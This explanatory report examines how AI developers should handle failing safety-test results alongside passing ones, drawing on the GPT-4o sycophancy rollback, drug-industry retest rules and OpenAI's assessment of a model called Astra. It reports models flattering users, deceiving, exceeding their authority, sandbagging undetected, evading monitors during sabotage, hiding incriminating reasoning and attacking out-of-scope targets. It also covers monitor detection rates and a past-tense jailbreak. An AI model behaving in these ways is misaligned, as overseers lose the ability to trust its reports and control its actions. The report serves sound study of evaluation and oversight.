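|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

The original method's result barely changed when the list of hazards became almost certainly incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the list, so their result falls as that confidence falls. They would not calculate the last figure, because nobody could judge the argument sound with so little confidence in the list. They give the same reply to the example with 20 claims, where the weak claim would stop the assessment before anyone calculated an average.

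This reply works for a claim that is almost certainly false. It is less convincing for a claim held with, say, 60% confidence, because someone has to decide whether 60% is enough to treat the claim as true. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for how strong evidence must be. If an assessor accepts the claim, averaging could still hide the doubt about it.

A third criticism is that the result can depend on how people divide the argument. Two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If engineers split the first into ten smaller claims, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived and reply that confidence in each smaller claim would normally be lower. A better reply is to use their formula for weighted parts. If the first claim accounts for half the risk, its ten parts should together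 have half the weight, and the result is still 72.5%.

These replies deal with most of the specific examples but do not supply the missing validation. Bloomfield and Rushby also demonstrate their method through examples, so nobody knows whether claims given 95% confidence are true 95% of the time. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one a positive one.

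Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. The method is therefore most defensible when used to compare arguments and find their weak points. It does not justify approving a system just because its score has reached 95%.

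### Assurance 2.0 applied to frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a template for an AI safety case. The template uses an inability argument to support its top claim, that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two of its other claims are that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

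They expanded a small part of the second claim. In their hypothetical example, the developer promises to take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This depends on three steps:

1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
2. Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the top claim is false.

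The argument also assumes there are no delays between the steps. Barrett and colleagues added two defeaters. The first is that attackers sometimes exploit weaknesses for a long time before anyone notices, which challenges the first step. The second is hypothetical evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure, which challenges the third step.

Their confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. They multiplied these to get about 22%, and also used the more cautious method of adding up the doubts, which gave zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these formulas for most arguments, but they re-examined this example and found multiplication correct because each step depends on the one before it. The low score therefore comes from low confidence in the steps, not from an outdated formula.

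Barrett and colleagues also calculated that 95% confidence in a part of the case with only seven components would require 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect high confidence in a full safety case to be even harder to reach, though several separate arguments for the same claim could help.

Some of the inputs require forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. Barrett and colleagues tested using AI to produce these forecasts. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an old and small OpenAI model, different expert roles and had them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. The panel's estimates were a 69% chance that serious attacks would stay undisclosed and a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage a shutdown.

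Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues consider an advantage over human judgment. But the panel's 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 selected questions about world events, though this does not establish that it can judge doubts about a safety case.

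AI also creates difficulties that a better calculation cannot remove. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases, like fault trees, depend on known ways to fail. They also depend on detailed specifications, which trained AI systems do not have. A company that builds on another developer's model may find that the model has changed without notice.

Developers can no longer use the inability argument for systems with capabilities like those of GPT-6.2 Astra. A cyber safety case for that model would have to rest on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

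### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

The writer of a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning shaped by what a person wants to achieve. An obvious danger is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A company that has spent a great deal on a system has a strong reason to accept a weak explanation for a failing result.

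Assurance 2.0 has two main protections. One is to ask for the likelihood ratio of the evidence as well as the final probability. Bloomfield and Rushby show why this matters with an invented example, in which software that passes its tests has a 99.5% chance of being correct. That figure mostly reflects what the engineers believed at the start, because the inputs imply that the chance was already 98.5% before the tests, and incorrect software would also pass 33% of the time.

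The other protection is the search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company join it with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Outsiders are important because a team that writes its own defeaters may choose ones it can answer. They can help only if they see enough of the evidence and the company isn't free to dismiss their objections.

The criticism that safety cases are biased is a good reason to distrust one that only its writers have checked. It is a weaker reason to abandon safety cases, since a company that only lists its test results has the same incentives and may never write down the assumptions a critic would attack. This does not establish how often safety cases lead to wrong approvals, or whether companies that use them make fewer mistakes.

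A fair process can still go wrong if the company answers its failing results one at a time. Suppose it has ten defeaters and an explanation for each that is 90% likely to be right. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, but if the explanations are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Bloomfield and Rushby's limit on the number of minor doubts covers the failures that a company accepts, and the company needs a similar check on those it believes it has explained.

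## Investigating a failing result before setting it aside

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some of its testers had said the new version felt slightly off, but the other results looked good. Four days after the release started, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

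### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before such a release. Offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user could do, but also covered answers about subjects like suicide and health. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how much they used it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company informally called a "vibe check".

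The update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH too readily prolonged conversations and praised the user.

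The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, which matters because a company can test for a named fault much more easily than for a feeling that something is wrong. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

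OpenAI decided to launch because the trial users liked the model. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

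### Why the good results could not settle the doubt

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

| Good result | What it measured | Likely effect of sycophancy on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Little |
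| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users | Little |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and repeat use | Higher |

The A/B tests were especially poor evidence against the testers' doubt, because many people enjoy flattery. Suppose 80% of sycophantic updates would win an A/B test, but only 50% of balanced ones would. A win would then multiply by 1.6 the odds that an update is sycophantic, so OpenAI should have become slightly more worried about sycophancy after seeing the result that persuaded it to launch.

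A sycophancy test might not have caught the problem either. In *is chatgpt actually fixed now*, a former OpenAI tester asks what such tests would have shown if the company had run them. The results could have depended heavily on how the tests were designed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that models scored 20 percentage points lower on resistance to sycophancy when they answered multiple-choice questions than when they answered in their own words.

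After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Most importantly, it committed to treating faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good.

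OpenAI has since held back a model because of its behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to exceed its authority. Tests had detected these faults, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would block a model on a tester's impression alone.

### The coverage check

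Before a company uses a pass to offset a failure, it needs to ask whether the passing test would probably have failed if the reported fault were real. If the test was just as likely to pass with the fault as without it, the pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence against the fault. Adding more such passes doesn't change this.

To investigate the invented agent's unexplained login, the company would count how many of the 1,000 office tasks had both a usable password in an open file and a vague instruction. If none did, the clean record would be irrelevant to the login. If five did, the company would have five relevant passes, which, by the method used earlier for clean runs, are compatible with the agent misusing the password up to 45% of the time in such tasks.

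*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies a similar check to a whole argument. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly work against its developers, because tests showed that it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. The external reviewers wrote a "counter-case" arguing that the evidence was not good enough. They objected that the awareness tests were narrow and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. It was also unclear what tools the model might have in real use, and DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

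A critic could abuse the coverage check by describing the fault so narrowly that no existing test covers it. If the critic defines the fault as a login to a particular server on a particular day, for example, no office task will match it exactly. Investigators can prevent this by writing down the suspected fault in general terms before they look at the passing tests. "The agent uses credentials it finds without permission" is specific enough to test and general enough for an ordinary test to cover. A passing test with partial coverage should then count in proportion to how likely it was to catch the fault.

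### Confirming the event and checking the test

If no passing result resolves the failure, the company has to investigate it in six steps: confirm that the event happened, check the test's setup and grading, repeat the test under the same conditions, test the same claim by another method, look for the cause, and record the decision. This order saves work because there is no point in repeating a broken test or explaining an event that never happened.

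Drug manufacturers follow a similar order when a batch of medicine fails a laboratory test. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) advises them to start investigating before discarding the tested material. The laboratory supervisor talks to the analyst, examines the raw data, rechecks the calculations and confirms that the instruments worked. The supervisor should not assume a cause in advance.

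An AI company can do much the same. It should first save the transcript, the logs, the exact version of the model and a copy of the test environment. Someone then reads the whole transcript, checks what permissions the system had, and grades the result again without seeing the original grade. For the login, this includes comparing the server's records with the agent's report of what it did and asking the engineer what the instruction meant.

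If a company finds clear evidence of a laboratory error, the FDA wants it to invalidate the result. If the evidence is unclear, the company must not blame the laboratory and must investigate fully. The EPA is less strict about conflicting water data and lets a state give a weak dataset less weight. The FDA also expects laboratory errors to be fairly rare, so a company that keeps finding them has a problem with its laboratory.

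If a grader misread the failing transcript, the company also has to recheck passes from the same grader.

### Repeating the test without hunting for a pass

Repeating a test can show whether a failure was a fluke, but a company can also keep repeating it until the system passes. Suppose each run of a test has an independent 80% chance of catching any unsafe system. If the company allows up to three runs and clears the system after any pass, it detects an unsafe system only if the system fails all three, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. With up to ten runs, it would detect only 11% of unsafe systems.

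The drug industry calls this "testing into compliance". *FDA's new guidance for industry* (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2007) cites the 1993 court case *USA v Barr Laboratories* as a warning against it. GMPSOP, a website on drug-manufacturing procedures, advises laboratories that retest for microbes to fix the number of retests in advance and set a point at which testing stops.

A better rule would be for the AI company to run the test exactly twice more after a failure and set the failure aside only if both reruns pass. The table compares the rules for a test that also fails 10% of safe systems.

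| Rule | Unsafe systems detected | Safe systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no retest | 80% | 10% |
| Up to three runs, clear on any pass | 51% | 0.1% |
| After a failure, two more runs; clear only if both pass | 77% | 1.9% |
| Three runs for every system; flag if at least two fail | 90% | 2.8% |

The two-retest rule removes about four-fifths of the false alarms and lowers sensitivity by only about 3 percentage points. Testing every system three times detects more unsafe systems, because it can also catch those that passed the first run, but the company then has to retest every system that passes.

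Retesting corrects only errors that vary from run to run, so it cannot help if a grader always misreads a certain model's outputs or a model always recognises the test.

The two-retest rule is also wrong for a capability probe, because one valid success proves the ability. To estimate how often the agent can break in, the company should add new attempts to the old ones. Suppose it runs another 20 attempts and the agent succeeds once. The second set alone gives a rate of 5%, which would meet a limit of 10%, but the two sets together give 7 successes in 40, or 17.5%. The company can discard the first 20 attempts only if it finds they were invalid.

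### Testing the same claim by another method

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes two purposes of outside assessment that are just as useful for an internal investigation. One is "confirmation", in which the assessor reruns the developer's test or reviews its design and reasoning. The other is "robustness", in which the assessor chooses a different method to examine the safety claim.

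Rerunning a test, reviewing its design, and using a different method can each find problems that the others would miss. Rerunning a test often exposes software bugs, biased scoring, or a result that depends on small changes in wording. Reviewing the design can show that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving more than real attacks, but it cannot catch a mistake that appears only when the test runs. A different method can reveal a danger that the original test could not detect.

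Repeating the A/B test on GPT-4o would probably not have helped. Users would still have liked the flattery, so the model would most likely have done well again. OpenAI needed a different method that tested for sycophancy.

One option today is Williams and colleagues' simulated deployment, in which a new model continues real conversations that users had with an earlier model. It shows how the new model behaves in ordinary use, whereas many safety tests use prompts chosen because they were difficult or likely to cause a failure. But a simulated deployment of GPT-4o would have revealed the sycophancy only if OpenAI had told the grader to look for it.

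Even a small change of method can change a test result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training, so a model that refuses the original wording may still comply when the request is reworded.

A different method has its own weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside assessors' methods vary in quality and that few people have both the testing skills and the specialist knowledge. Assessors who choose their own method may also test a different claim, so a pass from them needs the same coverage check as any other pass.

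### Finding the cause and recording the decision

Drug companies have to investigate a failing result even after they reject the batch, because the same cause may have affected other batches. The FDA requires the investigation to cover medicine that has already gone out to customers.

The GPT-4o episode shows why it is sensible to investigate a failing result before setting it aside. OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, the company had gone back to GG, a version from March that was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

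GPT-4o remained in use, in various versions, until February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. The claims cover much more than the few days when HH was available, and the lawsuits do not prove that the model caused the harm. But they suggest that a fault first reported to the company as a complaint about tone can be serious.

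An investigation may not find a cause, because a model's behaviour comes from its training as a whole and there may be no equivalent of a laboratory's spilled sample or broken instrument. The company can still test possible causes, for example by retraining a small model without the suspected data, or by removing the agent's stored notes and replaying the session.

The written record should contain:

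- the failing result and the claim it concerns;
- every run of the test, including those that passed;
- the checks that investigators made and what they found;
- the cause, or a statement that nobody found one;
- the decision, the reasons for it and the name of the person who made it;
- any objection from the person who reported the failure.

Without the list of runs, a reader cannot tell whether the final pass came on the second run or the tenth.

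### Who has to prove what

Under the FDA's approach, a failing result stands if the investigation ends without an answer. Anyone who wants to set the result aside must clearly establish that the laboratory made an error.

This rule suits AI because the developer has the model, the logs and the staff, so it is in the best position to find an error, and because it also gains from a release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, not to find as many failures as possible. That charge is sweeping, and bad motives aren't needed to explain what happened with GPT-4o. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, blames a simple error in training and evaluation and points out that researchers naturally trust what they can measure. The burden of proof helps in either case, because it stops a team, whether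 biased or honest, from dismissing a failure just because the other results look good.

The main objection to requiring an explanation for a failing result before setting it aside is that AI companies may be unable to give one. Drug companies can often trace an error to an instrument or an analyst, but an AI failure may never have a clear explanation. An AI company that cannot explain a failure could also lose months of work, whereas a drug company may lose one batch.

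How much a company must show before setting aside a failing result should therefore depend on how severe the harm could be. If the failure points to something severe, like an attack on a real network, the company should set it aside only after showing that the result was invalid or that it does not undermine the safety claim, as with a defeater in a safety case. Otherwise the company has to change the system and test it again. For a mild fault, such as occasional rudeness, passing under the retest rule can be enough even if nobody finds the cause.

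The person who sets aside a failing result should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. In drug manufacturing, the quality unit leads the full investigation and the production department contributes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises OpenAI for relying on its Safety Advisory Group to judge whether safeguards are sufficient without committing to proof in advance. Some judgment is unavoidable, but it is easier to check if the company has written down beforehand what would justify setting a result aside.

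The failure should count until the investigation is over. An unreleased system should stay unreleased, although testing can continue in isolation. If people already use the system, the company can limit the affected function while it investigates, much as OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before the full rollback. Before it returns users to an older version, it should check that version for the same fault. Like the preliminary list for rivers, the investigation needs a deadline, after which an unexplained severe failure becomes a flag.

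### When the concern is only vague

The GPT-4o episode is weak evidence of how reliable testers' unease is. People remember the case because the testers were right, and nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers had felt the same about models that turned out to be fine. The episode alone therefore doesn't justify letting any tester's unease block a release.

Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to consider before the release, and argues that many models feel odd. For instance, many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than the version before it, but its faults were fairly minor. Lambert also says that testers find it hard to identify what is wrong and can easily convince themselves that a model is good or bad.

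If every concern could block a release, there would be many false alarms. If ten testers each had concerns about 10% of sound models, independently of one another, 65% of sound models would draw an objection from at least one tester. Testers might then keep quiet to avoid holding up their colleagues' work.

A tester's vague concern should trigger a short investigation with a fixed end date. The company can ask the tester for a few conversations that seemed wrong and a description of what they have in common, but it can't reasonably ask for proof. If the pattern could cause serious harm and no existing test covers it, the company should delay the release until it has tested for it.

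For GPT-4o, such a test could have been simple. OpenAI could have shown reviewers 100 pairs of unlabeled replies, one from the new version and one from the old, and asked which flattered the user more. If the versions were equally flattering, the chance of reviewers picking the new one at least 70 times would be less than 1 in 10,000. Because the old version was sycophantic too, this comparison alone could have understated the problem. Reviewers would also have needed to judge each reply against a fixed standard. OpenAI already had one in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

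## How AI developers decide on mixed results

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy for judging whether a model is dangerous. Under all three, a failing test result usually starts a review, in which people inside the company judge the evidence as a whole.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

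The decision takes five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a level.
2. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.
3. The group decides that the model has reached the level, decides that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.
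4. If the model has reached the level, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, to decide whether a model's capability is High or Critical. A score above an indicative threshold therefore doesn't settle the question. OpenAI doesn't state how much weight it gives each piece of evidence, so an outsider who knew every test result still couldn't work out the verdict.

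Low scores can get less scrutiny. If no automated test reaches its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the level and recommend no further action. Yet OpenAI regards any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model is below the level, unless the company sets the test's threshold well below the level it is meant to detect. The framework does address sandbagging, one cause of misleading scores. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI will either find a test method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

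### The unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the old version dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

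OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework. Its *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. In May, the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The April 2025 version therefore appears to be the newest full text, although OpenAI has since added rules in blog posts.

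### Four sets of rules

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | What one failing result triggers | Whether passes can offset it | Who decides |
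|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Review by the Safety Advisory Group, and further tests if the group wants them | Yes, as part of an overall judgment | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's advice |
| Anthropic | An assessment of the risk, which the company explains in a published Risk Report | Yes, as part of an overall assessment | Anthropic's leadership |
| Google DeepMind | An assessment of how close the model is to a "critical capability level", and a plan for responding | Yes, if the assessment finds that the model is still below the level | A governance body inside the company |
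| EU code | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable; if it is not, the company must reduce it before going ahead | Yes for evidence about the same risk, but not between different risks | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

The EU code combines two of the rules described earlier. Companies can weigh all their evidence about a single risk, such as cyberattacks, but each risk must be acceptable on its own, and so must the combined risk. If a model is very unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, the company cannot count that in the model's favor when assessing its hacking ability. This fits the earlier argument that tests of separate pathways to harm should not offset one another.

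The code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests and uncertain safeguards. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different verdicts on the same results. Under all four sets of rules, the developer makes the first decision about its own model.

### Treating a model as dangerous before the finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without human help:

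- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop working ways to exploit them;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its statement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, even though it had not found that the model was Critical. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

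This is precautionary classification, which means treating a system as over a threshold because the evidence cannot rule that out. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI cites a related precedent from June 2025, when it started to strengthen its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

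The earlier formula for the cost of errors helps explain why this is sensible, because a false alarm costs much less with some precautions than with others. Suppose a miss would cost 100 units, moving the model into an isolated environment would cost 1, and delaying its release for months would cost 25. If either measure would prevent the whole loss, isolation is worthwhile when the probability that the model is unsafe is above about 1%, and delay is worthwhile above 20%. At 10%, the company should isolate the model and keep testing before it decides on a delay.

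It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability. Failed attempts to find a capability can't completely rule it out, so a company that required certainty would have to treat every capable model as Critical. If it required very little evidence, it could clear almost any model. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a useful test only if the company has specified beforehand what evidence would rule the capability out.

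After a precautionary classification, staff may also see little point in finding out whether the model really is over the threshold, because the safeguards are already in place. But the answer affects how strong the safeguards should be and what the company should expect from the next model.

### From suspicion to a finding

OpenAI kept testing Astra, and on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it found that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously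 unknown flaws.

Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser test, opening a file was enough to let Astra run commands on the computer.

OpenAI followed the order of investigation recommended in the previous section. It first considered whether the failing result was invalid, then tested the same claim with new material and by another method. The expert tests demonstrated the ability directly, so good results on other tests could not have cancelled them.

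The definition refers to "many" well-protected systems and flaws of "all severity levels", while the expert tests in OpenAI's account covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether these successes would extend to other systems. It decided that they would, which led to the stricter verdict.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the finding. It restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

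Under the framework, OpenAI may release a model with a Critical finding if the safeguards are good enough. But it must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard", and version 2 contains no such standard. In that version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It has described the safeguards it built for Astra in some detail, but outsiders have no published standard to compare them with.

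OpenAI argued that its safeguards covered both misuse and harmful acts by the model on its own initiative. Its evidence on misuse included a test using requests designed to get around the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone, but it does not estimate the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for suspicious accounts.

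For the second pathway, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that imitated the benchmark, while Astra never did. By the rule of three, zero attempts in 100 such tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform in tests, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

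These findings affect how far the good results can be trusted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour. If it caught only 60% of Astra's, Astra's true rate would be about a third lower than Sol's, rather than half. If it caught only 40%, the two rates would be about equal. OpenAI points out that it found the evasion mostly when it had instructed Astra to evade, so such a large drop in detection may be unlikely in ordinary work.

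The sandbagging result does not weaken the Critical finding, because a model cannot fake a successful attack by underperforming. But it leaves more doubt about any conclusion that Astra lacks other dangerous abilities. OpenAI's rule of assuming a cautious upper bound when a model may be sandbagging matters most for those conclusions.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company wrote that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the clean results together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that the model recognises tests.

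Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a conflicting result. In simulated tests with some safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra sometimes completed attacks on targets outside its task, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

This may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra was more likely to stay within its authorised scope, because the rate of completed attacks depends on ability as well as tendency. In an invented example, an older model attempts an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 4% of runs. A newer model attempts an attack in only 20% of runs but succeeds in 80% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 16% of runs. Without safeguards, the newer model is more dangerous even though it has a weaker tendency to attack.

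The scenarios also differed, so OpenAI's tests may have missed situations in which Astra misbehaves. Either way, Astra's clean record in OpenAI's honeypots was not enough to show that the model generally stays within its task.

### A model withheld after alignment tests

By contrast, OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Internal tests, described in the previous section, had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

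Under the framework, a behavioural failure can be decisive for a model like this. OpenAI lists several claims a company could make to argue that a capable model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative: that the model cannot act alone, that its values are sound, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or that it lacks the access it would need. Tests that show deception and disregard for instructions undermine the claims about values and instructions. OpenAI would then have to rely much more on oversight and restricted access, but it had already found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors.

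The decision delayed only one model. OpenAI published safety information for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and also released GPT-6.1 Sol and, later, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, withholding the most capable version of a new model is expensive, and this is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI letting failed behavioural tests block a release.

### When two measures of research disagree

Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 5.5 conflicted in a different way. An internal measure of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude carries out had been rising, which suggested that AI was starting to automate the work. But Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

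Both results can be right, because when AI takes over a share of the work, the whole project does not speed up by the same percentage. Suppose AI does a quarter of a research project instantly, and people take as long as before to do the rest. The project now takes 75% of the original time, so the pace rises by a third. If AI instead takes half as long as people did to do its quarter, the pace rises by only about 14%. To double the pace, AI would have to cut the total time in half.

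The conflict therefore depends on which claim the threshold concerns. If the danger is that AI research will move too fast for people to oversee, the pace of research is the more direct measure. But it gives a late warning, since a company cannot call an increase "sustained" until it has lasted for some time. The share of work that AI does could give an earlier warning, although it may rise for a long time without any dangerous change in pace.

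OpenAI has two criteria for the Critical level in self-improvement, and a model reaches the level if it meets either one. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is that the model amounts to a research scientist of superhuman ability. The second, a lagging indicator, is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A model found to have the ability is therefore rated Critical even if development has not sped up that much. This one-failure rule suits a danger that the lagging indicator would detect only after it had begun.

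### Reviews during training

OpenAI's rules used to focus mainly on the decision to release a model. Since the summer of 2026, the company has also put checks on training and internal use. In November, it described three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The reviewers look for different evidence at each stage. During research, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out of the isolation. When employees and then customers use the model, it has wider access, so its behaviour matters more. A weak alignment result might therefore be tolerable in an isolated environment but a reason to block internal use. For Astra,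 OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, which makes them gates in the sense used earlier.

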